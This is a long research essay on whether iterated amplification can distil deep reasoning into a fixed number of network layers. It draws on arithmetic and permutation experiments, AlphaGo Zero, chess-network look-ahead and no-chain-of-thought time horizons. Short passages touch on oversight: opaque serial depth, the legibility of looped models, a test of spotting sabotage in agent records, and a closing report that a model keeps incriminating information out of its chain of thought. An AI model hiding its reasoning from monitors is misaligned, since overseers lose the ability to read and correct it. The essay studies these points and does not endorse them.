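This experiment has one of the longest successful sequences of rounds, but the work per pass hardly grows. The model writes a sum starting with the lowest digit. To find each digit, it needs the two digits being added in that column and the carry, which it can recover from the previous column of the question and answer. A 100-digit sum therefore takes about 100 passes, each doing roughly the same work as a pass in a 16-digit sum. The one-level argument holds here because the growing chain of dependencies runs through the written digits rather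 than through additional layers.

Answering a question immediately requires more of a model's layers when the answer depends on a chain of facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, which has 12 layers, on invented facts about 500 people and 20 relations, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The training data contained every individual fact and some questions that combined facts, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test used the remaining combinations.

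The table gives the smallest amount of data they tried that brought accuracy above 80%. They did not try smaller amounts for two relations.

| Relations in the chain | Possible questions | Training questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million |

Each additional relation multiplied the required data by ten. When trained on half of the two million questions, the model was right only 6% of the time on four-relation chains, but when trained on all of them it was right every time. The model had therefore learned to combine facts in ways it had not seen, instead of storing each combined answer.

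To find out why longer chains needed so many more questions, the researchers restricted the first two relations in a four-relation chain to one possibility each. The original 20,000 questions were then enough, so the need for more came from the number of possible combinations of relations rather than the number of facts to link.

Introducing longer chains gradually reduced the amount of training data needed considerably, but that amount still grew with the length of the chain. Mixing shorter chains into the training data helped only a little. This difference is good evidence for the order in which iterated amplification trains its student. The teacher could also generate the extra questions and answers automatically, although with a tenfold increase per step, the number required would become very large after a few more steps.

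Even with the curriculum, the trained network found the people in the chain one after another in successive layers, and the number of layers it needed grew in proportion to the number of relations. The doubling shortcut for lookups within a text is harder to use here because the facts are stored in the weights. The network would have to store the combined jumps there too, and their number grows quickly. Without the shortcut, if each round of amplification doubled the length of the chain, each round would require about twice as many layers as the one before.

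### How many permutations fit in one pass

The word problem of A₅ is to compute the combined result of a list of permutations. It tests depth more directly because no constant-depth method is known for it. He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four and eight layers on it, without letting them write intermediate results.

The networks did receive help during training, because they had to output the running product (the result of all the permutations so far) at each position in the list. Every training example therefore contained questions of every length, from one permutation to the whole list. The networks trained on easy and hard questions together, much as the rounds overlapped in the 2018 implementation of iterated amplification.

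He and colleagues then measured how far each network could track the running product. They counted a position as tracked if the network was right at least 90% of the time there and at every earlier position. The last column shows how many times a list of one permutation must double to reach that length, which is also the number of rounds needed if each round halves the list.

| Layers | Permutations tracked | Doublings |
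|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | about 30 | 4.9 |
| 8 | about 110 | 6.8 |

For a given number of layers, the limit barely changed as the lists got longer. With two layers, accuracy on the full list had collapsed at 16 permutations, and with four layers, it had collapsed at 64. With eight layers, accuracy was still 89% at 64 permutations.

Each doubling of the number of layers therefore added about two rounds. The number of permutations tracked is close to twice the square of the number of layers. If that pattern continued, 60 layers could track about 7,200 permutations, or about 13 rounds' worth. This is far fewer than the 2⁶⁰ permutations that 60 layers could handle if each layer merged neighbouring pairs perfectly. But this extrapolation relies on only three measurements, and the eight-layer result may be too low because the longest lists used for the comparison had only 128 permutations.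 At 256, the fixed training budget was no longer enough even for groups that a shallow network can handle.

### A failure well within the available depth

In another experiment, He and colleagues let four-layer networks write some of the running products before answering. Networks that wrote every product were always right. Those that wrote only every second, fourth or eighth product, and so on, did no better than guessing. He and colleagues present this as evidence that a chain of thought helps only when its length grows with the question.

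The result does not fit that explanation well. A chain with every second product still grows with the list, with one step for every two permutations. Each step only has to combine the last written product with two more permutations. Other four-layer networks in the same study tracked about 30 permutations in a single pass, so a four-layer network should easily have been able to combine three.

The amount of data does not seem to be the problem either. Three elements of A₅ can be combined in 60³, or 216,000, ways. Training on lists of 16 permutations used 6,000 batches of 256, or about 1.5 million lists. If the network wrote every second product, seven of the eight written products in each list would combine three elements. That gives about 50 examples of each combination, so even a network that memorised the results would have had enough data.

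The most likely explanation is that training failed to find a solution. Knowing only two of three random permutations in A₅ leaves all 60 products equally likely. A network that has learned to use only two of them therefore predicts no better than one that has learned nothing, so this partial progress doesn't lower the training loss. Running products avoid the problem by providing a target after each permutation.

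An appendix to the same paper supports this explanation. When the only target was the final answer, the networks did no better than guessing on any of the groups the researchers tested. They failed even at adding just eight numbers on a clock with 60 positions, which a shallow network can do by counting. Networks given running totals as targets did solve that problem. The researchers write that these failures neither support nor test their theorems. The same should apply to the networks that wrote every second product.

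The appendix also describes a case where longer training did not help. Networks trained only on final answers could not learn whether the combination of 16 to 64 permutations was even or odd, and one was still at chance after 120,000 steps. Most networks trained with running products learned it, for lists of up to 128 permutations.

These experiments suggest that staging can help a network learn, but none of them took a network beyond what its layers can compute, and the theorems rule out any training method that would. Staging clearly succeeded only on tasks that had a shallow solution or where producing the answer itself gave the network more passes. On A₅, the number of layers still determined how far the networks could go, even though they had a target at every position.

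However, the measured limits may be lower than the true ones. Multiplication seemed to need 24 layers until a better training method made it possible with 12, and a four-layer network could similarly turn out to track more than the 30 permutations measured. Staged training could move a network closer to its true limit without changing that limit.

Combining the two designs would separate these possibilities. Researchers could train a four-layer network to write every running product on A₅, then delete the products gradually, as in Stepwise Internalization. If the network learned to stay accurate while writing only every second product, that would confirm that the earlier failure was a failure of learning. They could then keep deleting products until accuracy collapsed, and repeat the experiment with eight layers. If the eight-layer network could lose more products before collapsing, and deleting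 them more slowly did not help, the number of permutations between written products would be a good estimate of how much one pass can absorb.

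## Game-playing networks trained on their own search

Repeated distillation has a much longer record in board games than in arithmetic. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, and AlphaZero, its successor for chess, shogi and Go, both train a fast network to predict the moves that a slow search chooses, and the next search uses the improved network. Christiano and colleagues call their method very similar. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) suggests that researchers could build candidate forms of amplification into AlphaGo Zero and learn early what works. The network has a fixed number of layers, so its strength without search indicates how much accumulated search one forward pass can absorb.

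### One round of AlphaGo Zero

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and a value, which estimates the current player's chance of winning. A Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to build a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. It favours moves that have led to good values so far, and moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The network evaluates the new position in one pass, and the search averages the resulting value into its estimate for every move on the path.

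After 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the search has usually visited strong moves more often than weak ones. The visit counts determine which move the program plays, and training adjusts the network's move probabilities to match them. In iterated amplification terms, the search program takes the role of H, the network's evaluations are the student's answers to subquestions, and the whole search is the teacher.

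AlphaGo Zero played against itself in batches of 25,000 games. Every 1,000 training steps produced a candidate network, which replaced the current network in generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it. The longest run lasted 40 days and 29 million games, or 1,160 batches. There may have been fewer rounds than batches, because a network kept generating games until a candidate replaced it.

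### How the horizon grows

Suppose a chess search looks exactly four moves ahead and the first network only counts pieces. The search then chooses moves by the piece count four moves later. Once the network has learned to predict the search's result, the next search uses that prediction to evaluate positions four moves ahead, so it takes account of eight moves. After r rounds the horizon is 4r moves, although each search still looks only four moves ahead.

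The unrolled tree grows much faster than the horizon. If each search evaluates 1,600 positions, and each evaluation stands for an earlier search of the same size, three rounds amount to about four billion evaluations. But most of this growth is in width. A search that always stops after four moves can evaluate all its final positions in parallel, so accumulated depth grows by a fixed amount per round, as it does with independent subquestions.

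AlphaGo Zero's search is more sequential because the results of earlier simulations determine where later ones go. It evaluated positions in groups of eight, so 1,600 simulations needed about 200 groups. The largest network had 40 blocks of layers. If the groups ran one after another, a search with that network could use up to 8,000 blocks in sequence, while the network had to predict the search's choice with only 40. Much of that sequential computation only saves work by directing the search to promising moves, and a far wider search could in principle do without it.

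### The result of the game

Unlike the four-move example, AlphaGo Zero trains the network's value to predict who won the game, not to match the search's own estimate. If a game lasts 200 moves, every position in it, including the opening, is labeled with the winner. This matters for the comparison with iterated amplification because information about the ending reaches the opening in the first round, instead of the 50 rounds it would take in the four-move example.

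Iterated amplification has no external objective, such as winning a game, to learn from. Christiano and colleagues name this as the key difference between their method and Expert Iteration, a closely related method in which a search also trains a network. Without such an objective, knowledge of distant consequences has to move up the tree to the student one level at a time, and mistakes move up with it. In Go, a mistaken evaluation sooner or later conflicts with the results of real games. The 55% test also uses real results to keep out candidates that have become weaker.

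AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, writes that people usually judge a Go program on a single scale, without separating its ability from whether it pursues the intended goal. The rules of Go define success on that scale, whereas in iterated amplification only the way H splits questions and combines the answers defines a good answer.

Training on game results still requires repeated rounds. Results of early games between nearly random players reveal little about a position, because the player with the better position often loses the advantage. The results become more informative as play improves. The network still learns its move probabilities from one search at a time.

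Training on game results does not add layers to the network, so it must still estimate each position in one pass. Go and chess are therefore weak evidence that a training signal can improve through hundreds of levels without outside help, and better evidence of how much a network can absorb from a good signal.

### Strength with and without search

Silver and colleagues entered the final network in a tournament without search, playing whichever move the network gave the highest probability. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.

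| Player | Uses search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's final network, using one pass per move and no search, played almost as well as AlphaGo Fan, a program that ran its search on 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion. Three hours into a shorter training run, AlphaGo Zero still chased captures like a human beginner, even when it searched with all 1,600 simulations per move. The final network without search was therefore much stronger than an early network with search, so it had learned much more than one round's worth of improvement.

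But search still added 2,130 points, which implies that the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program. The tournament allowed five seconds per move instead of the 0.4 seconds used in training, so the gap between the network and the search it was trained on was probably smaller. Even so, a gap this large suggests that after 40 days of training the loop had not reached a fixed point, where search would no longer help.

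Newer figures come mostly from chess, and they depend heavily on the opponents. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that one chess network without a tree search had a rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess but 2299 in a tournament of chess programs. That network, from Google DeepMind, compares the positions after each legal move, so it uses several evaluations per turn.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has a network that can choose a move in a single pass, without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports a Lichess rating above 2600 for a 15-layer version. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) rates the same version at 2268 on a scale anchored to a tournament of programs. With search, Leela had a rating of 3444 on a computer-chess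 list in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). The differences between these ratings don't measure what search adds, because the lists use different opponents and Leela's networks have changed.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network could play well by recognising patterns on the current board, without working out any future moves. Jenner and colleagues tested Leela's 15-layer network for signs of look-ahead on 22,500 chess puzzles that it solved in one pass and a weaker network did not. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the one the player makes after the opponent's reply.

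Leela's network keeps a separate internal state for each of the 64 squares. The researchers changed a detail of a puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered board. They then copied the state of one square from that run into a run on the original board. Copying the state of the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares not directly involved in the change or in the first or third move, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

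One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A simple classifier predicted the third move's destination from the network's internal states with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% from those of an untrained network.

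*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the seventh being the player's own fourth. The evidence was weaker for later moves. For the seventh move, the classifier's accuracy was low, though still better than with an untrained network, and Cruz places that move near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The same head in layer 12 responded to the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests that the network does not need a separate layer for each move.

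Cruz also tested puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, as expected if the network compares the two lines. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a newer Leela network, BT4, processes candidate moves largely in parallel. A network can use its width to process moves in parallel, but it may need more layers to follow a single line further.

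These experiments are good evidence that the network computes some consequences of a new position in one forward pass. They do not identify the full algorithm, and Cruz cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The puzzles were unusually tactical, so look-ahead may matter less in ordinary positions.

The network can take into account consequences more than seven moves ahead. It might judge correctly that a weak pawn will lose the game 40 moves later without representing any of those moves. A clearer example is the ladder in Go, a forced sequence in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones as it zigzags across the board. Reading out a ladder can take about 60 moves, as xela notes in *How LZ reads out ladders*. But the path is predictable, so the outcome often depends on whether a stone already stands in the way, and a network can check the path instead of playing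 out the moves. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* traced the ladder judgements of another Go program, Leela Zero, to a very small set of the network's components.

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, although human beginners learn them early. This may be because its convolutional layers pass information mainly between neighbouring points. At one point per layer, information would need 18 layers to cross a Go board.

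### Why the network stays behind its search

Sandmann and colleagues found direct evidence in Leela that a network can have enough depth but use it badly. The gap between AlphaGo Zero's network and its search therefore need not come from a lack of depth.

They read off the move that the network would choose after each layer. The rating of these moves was only 1117 after 12 of the 15 layers, then rose to 2268 over the last three. This rise doesn't necessarily mean that more layers would bring further large gains. Training fits the output stage to the last layer, so the earlier layers may hold useful results that it reads poorly.

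In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer, and later layers replaced it with a safer one. Sandmann and colleagues ran these positions through the search that produces Leela's training targets, and on average 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. The network therefore fell short of the search on moves that its intermediate layers had ranked first.

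The network failed about 1,140 of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues changed the internal states in one of its layers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 519 of the puzzles it had failed, but failed 129 it had solved. The change added no layers, so a lack of depth cannot explain those 519 failures, nearly half the total. Lin and colleagues describe an even simpler failure, in which BT4 gave 28.8% probability to a queen move that delivered immediate checkmate and 35.8% to a pawn capture that did not.

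The training data may be partly responsible. Sandmann and colleagues think the positions in these puzzles most likely never occurred in training, where playing safe was usually sensible. *Beyond Search-Imitation* points out that the training games come from players that use search, while a network playing alone makes different mistakes and reaches different positions. The network is also trained to match the search's visit counts rather than to win without search.

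Network design also matters. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of games and combined each with the same search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's convolutional network with a residual one, in which each block adds its output to its input, gained over 600 Elo points. The residual network was probably also deeper, so depth may explain part of that gain. Using one network to produce both the moves and the value gained about 600 more. Silver and colleagues attribute this second gain mainly to an internal representation that served both purposes, and partly to faster computation.

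Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that the team's convolutional networks had trouble relating distant squares. Without search, the transformer BT4 was nearly 300 points stronger than the best of them, according to the extract in smatovic's *Lc0 Blog Post*. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new transformer design made the full program over 100 points stronger. A network's size also limits how many patterns it can store, however many layers it has.

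Even a much deeper network would gain from search unless it already played perfectly. Search averages many evaluations, so one mistaken value matters less, and when it reaches checkmate it gets an exact result from the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second and benefited more from extra thinking time than the conventional program Stockfish did. A longer search can therefore widen the gap between the network's play with search and its play without it, without changing the network or its number of layers.

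## Language models answering with and without written reasoning

A language model that reasons in writing benefits from the extra passes through its network, much as a chess network benefits from search. When researchers make the model answer immediately, it has to produce its answer in one pass, like the distilled student in iterated amplification. Current models therefore give some idea of how much a large, well-trained network can do in one pass.

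### How deep current models are

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a system can carry out between readable steps. An ordinary language model's readable steps are its tokens, so the measure covers a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on this depth by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the text the model reads.

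| Model | Upper bound | Upper bound at the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. The length of the text hardly affects the bound. Going from one token to 131,072 adds 340 steps for the largest model.

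A cleverer circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps, so the true depths could be lower. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached a bound of 1,954 for the 1B model, less than half the earlier figure. They allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can replace several simpler ones. Of the model's 26 layers, 22 attend to at most 512 tokens and contribute 73 steps each. The other four attend to the whole preceding text and contribute 79 each, and choosing the output token adds 32. Depth figures vary so much with the counting method that they are useful mainly for comparison with others calculated in the same way.

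For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the width of the network and S is the length of the text. Each logarithm is rounded up. A 60-layer student with a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160 steps. Doubling the width would add 240 steps, and doubling the number of layers would add 5,160.

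None of the open reasoning models that Sheffield and colleagues examined has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If that pattern and the historical growth in training compute both continue, depth will increase by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. In the earlier example with three subquestions in sequence, accumulated depth roughly triples with each round of amplification. At 22% a year, depth takes about five and a half years to triple, so a student that had to carry out the tree step by step would gain enough depth for only one more round in that time.

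Some of the measured depth is also of little use for reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the deepest open models, a repeated normalisation procedure accounts for 12,200 steps. Each run handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high figure as a flaw in their measure.

They also hold that training a model to do several written steps in one pass, as Deng and colleagues did in staged experiments, adds no depth.

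A looped transformer adds depth without adding layers by running the data through the same block of layers several times before producing each token. Repeating the whole pass k times multiplies its depth by k, so a student that could loop more often in later rounds would no longer have a fixed depth.

The technology publication The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used this design in part of its Astra model. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. In the same dispute, Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

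The statement is less informative than it sounds, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies describe a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth. They add that the models OpenAI released between GPT-4 and Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors and still fit Pachocki's description.

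### Time horizons without written reasoning

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it, and defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimated this horizon for models that had to answer without a chain of thought. The researchers estimated how long people take on each question, fitted a curve to the model's success rate at different lengths, and took the length where the curve crosses 50% as the horizon. For GPT-5.5, this gave a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

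Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* separately tested models on mathematics problems without written reasoning. It put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and found that the horizon of Anthropic's leading models had doubled every nine months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the same model's horizon at 320 minutes when it could reason in writing, about 90 times as long. A later correction lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also used software tasks instead of mathematics problems and let the models use tools, so written reasoning explains only part of the difference.

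The horizon doubles every nine months and depth every three to four years. At those rates, the horizon would grow about 24-fold while depth doubled once. Most of the improvement in answering without written reasoning must therefore come from something other than extra depth, such as better shortcuts, more stored knowledge or greater width. This somewhat supports the one-level argument, because it shows that networks can keep making better use of a nearly fixed number of layers. It doesn't show whether they can do so on questions that have no shortcut.

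Astra's results rose even faster, and they are harder to summarise. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a run of 37 tests from the *Think Fast* suite, 31 of which need only a single-token answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning on some of those 31 tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
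| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual pattern puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

Astra got at least 98% on ten of the tests, which left too few hard questions to locate its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The fitted curve put the horizon at 2.5 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks in the suite. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests with tasks of between two and 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. When they instead left out the tests Astra had nearly completed, the estimate was 9.2 minutes. They judge that the horizon lies between eight minutes and an hour,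 and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

One reader objected that the upper limit depends largely on the imaginary tests. From the measured data, this reader would conclude only that Astra's horizon, if it has one, is probably above eight minutes, and would not be surprised if Astra solved 60% of real tasks lasting two to four hours. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles and would presumably fail longer versions of them.

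Even the low estimates of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without written reasoning are ahead of an earlier forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* notes that *Think Fast*, published in June 2026, predicted a horizon above seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

However, a single horizon is a poor measure of depth. Among the 16 tests that gave usable individual estimates, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen to 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage in records of an AI agent's actions. A person takes a long time to read such a record line by line, but a transformer can look at all the lines at once. A small puzzle like KenKen takes a person much less time, yet solving it may require a chain of deductions, each depending on the last. Hard Sudoku puzzles also have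 this structure, and Sudoku was among the tests on which Astra improved least.

The lookup test is closer to the theory. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups. If the facts are in the prompt, ten lookups take about 11 layers when followed one at a time, or five with the doubling shortcut. A large model should have well over 11 layers, so GPT-5.5's score of 63% probably reflects how it had learned to use its layers, although Astra may also have more of them.

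Filler tokens give more direct evidence that depth is often not what limits a model. When the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics problem, Astra's accuracy rose from 77% to about 89%. Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel during a forward pass but don't add sequential steps, so the original pass was already deep enough for the problems that Astra gained.

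### Erasing a model's reasoning

Another way to measure what written reasoning contributes is to let a model finish its chain of thought and then remove it. He and colleagues did this with four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced the reasoning with irrelevant filler text and forced the model to answer immediately.

The erasure lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, scored highest after the erasure. On two years of problems from AIME, a harder American competition, its accuracy fell by 82 points for one year and 69 for the other.

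He and colleagues also gave Qwen3-32B only the first quarter, half or three quarters of its reasoning, and it solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the 2024 AIME problems, respectively. The correct answer already appeared in the text they kept in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as removing the chain. The final pass therefore seems mainly to pick out an answer that earlier passes have written down, and to do little further reasoning.

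These large losses show that the models rely on their written reasoning, but not that a single pass is too shallow to solve the problems. Nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on MATH-500 or AIME. Erasing the reasoning measures only what one set of weights can do, and developers had trained those weights to write before answering. Filler in place of reasoning is also an unusual input, which could lower the score further.

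The multiplication experiments of Deng and colleagues show how misleading such a test can be. If they had removed their 12-layer network's written steps before the staged training began, it would probably have lost nearly all its accuracy on seven-digit problems. After that training, the same 12 layers solved nearly all of those problems without writing any steps.

The results of He and colleagues give a similar reason for caution. They gave Qwen3 models the word problem of A₅ as a puzzle about rotating an object. The prompt listed the result of each rotation from each of 60 orientations, and the model had to name the final orientation. With its full reasoning, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without reasoning, no model exceeded 3% accuracy at any length from four to 16 rotations.

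Two comparisons suggest that depth did not cause this collapse. The models did equally badly on two other 60-element groups whose word problems have a ceiling of 1, so they failed even where a shallow solution exists. Also, the small four-layer networks that He and colleagues trained on A₅ tracked about 30 permutations in one pass. A 32-billion-parameter model that cannot combine four has plenty of depth that it never learned to use for this task.

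An erasure test would be better evidence if researchers first trained the model as well as they could to answer without written reasoning. A student in iterated amplification gets this training in every round, so the score of a model that hasn't had it probably understates what the student could absorb.

### Deep Cogito's models

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company that released its first Cogito models in April 2025, says it trains large language models with iterated distillation and amplification. It describes amplification as giving the model more computation to reach a better answer, and distillation as training the improved ability back into the weights. No person splits the questions, so the method is closer to AlphaGo Zero's than to the scheme of Christiano and colleagues.

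When it announced Cogito v2 in July 2025, the company said its largest model's reasoning chains were 60% shorter than those of DeepSeek's R1 at similar performance. It attributed the shorter chains to the model having internalised part of the reasoning process. The figure is the company's own, and the two models differ in many ways besides this training method.

Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show how much reasoning moved into a single pass. A chain cut from 1,000 tokens to 400 still takes 400 passes, which give the model far more depth than one. The deleted tokens may also have contributed no serial reasoning, since long chains often contain repetition, abandoned attempts and checks of results that were already right. A model can drop these without absorbing any reasoning.

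The theorems by He and colleagues limit such shortening only once the remaining steps all depend on earlier ones, and current models seem far from that point. In the rotation puzzle, written reasoning began to help the Qwen3 models only when they could use at least 512 tokens, even though combining four rotations takes only four lookups.

An outside check of Deep Cogito's claim would need versions of one model saved after each round. Researchers could test each version, with reasoning switched off, on new problems that require a known number of dependent steps. If each round let the model solve problems with more steps in one pass, and the gains continued for many rounds, that would be direct evidence for the one-level argument. General benchmark scores can't provide that evidence, because a model can also improve by learning more facts or by writing better reasoning.

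### Letting the student write

The student's developer can distil the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers, so that the student learns to write the steps itself and does not have to answer in one pass.

In January 2025, DeepSeek similarly used its large R1 model to produce about 800,000 training examples, most with written reasoning, and trained smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate them. Three of the four models in He and colleagues' erasure tests were trained this way. They lost more than half of the MATH-500 problems when their reasoning was erased, so they had mainly learned from R1 how to write useful reasoning. If they had been trained only on R1's final answers, they would have had to learn to reach those answers within their own layers.

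The result of iterated amplification depends on how much of the teacher's reasoning the student copies. In the earlier example with 60 layers, one run of the teacher consists of H's four decisions and three answers from helpers, in sequence. If the new student writes out these seven steps, it has seven passes instead of one, but it must still produce each helper's answer in a single pass. After the first round, the helpers themselves write seven steps to reach each answer, so a student that copies only the top level of the reasoning has to fit those seven steps into one pass. The student also uses the same number of passes in every round, so it remains a shallow circuit.

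The student avoids the problem completely only if it also writes out the helpers' reasoning, and the reasoning of their helpers, down to the first round. Its text then grows as fast as the accumulated depth. If each step takes one token and the model writes 100 tokens a second, the time needed for one answer would be as follows.

| Rounds | Tokens if the student writes every step | Time at 100 tokens a second |
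|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 79 | 0.8 seconds |
| 6 | 2,185 | 22 seconds |
| 10 | 177,145 | 30 minutes |

Answering in one pass would take a hundredth of a second in every row. A student that writes out the whole tree has enough depth, but it loses the speed that distillation was meant to provide. In the next round, H would also have to wait half an hour for each helper. Real steps usually take many tokens, so the times would be longer.

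A student could combine the two approaches by absorbing the lower levels and writing out only the upper ones. If it learned to answer third-round questions in one pass, a tenth-round question would take 6,559 tokens instead of 177,145, which would take about a minute. Each further level absorbed would cut the time to roughly a third. The student could then answer despite a limit on depth, though the limit would determine how quickly.

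Copying the teacher's steps also limits the student to H's way of splitting the question. If H added the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time, a student that imitated H would write out 999 additions and might never discover the formula for the sum.

The developer could instead let the student write any reasoning and reward it when its final answer matches the teacher's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training of this general kind, in which models learn through reinforcement to refine their thinking and try different strategies. The student could use a shortcut where it has found one and write more elsewhere. But its text would no longer have to follow steps that a person chose, so an overseer might learn less from reading it. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include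 incriminating information there.
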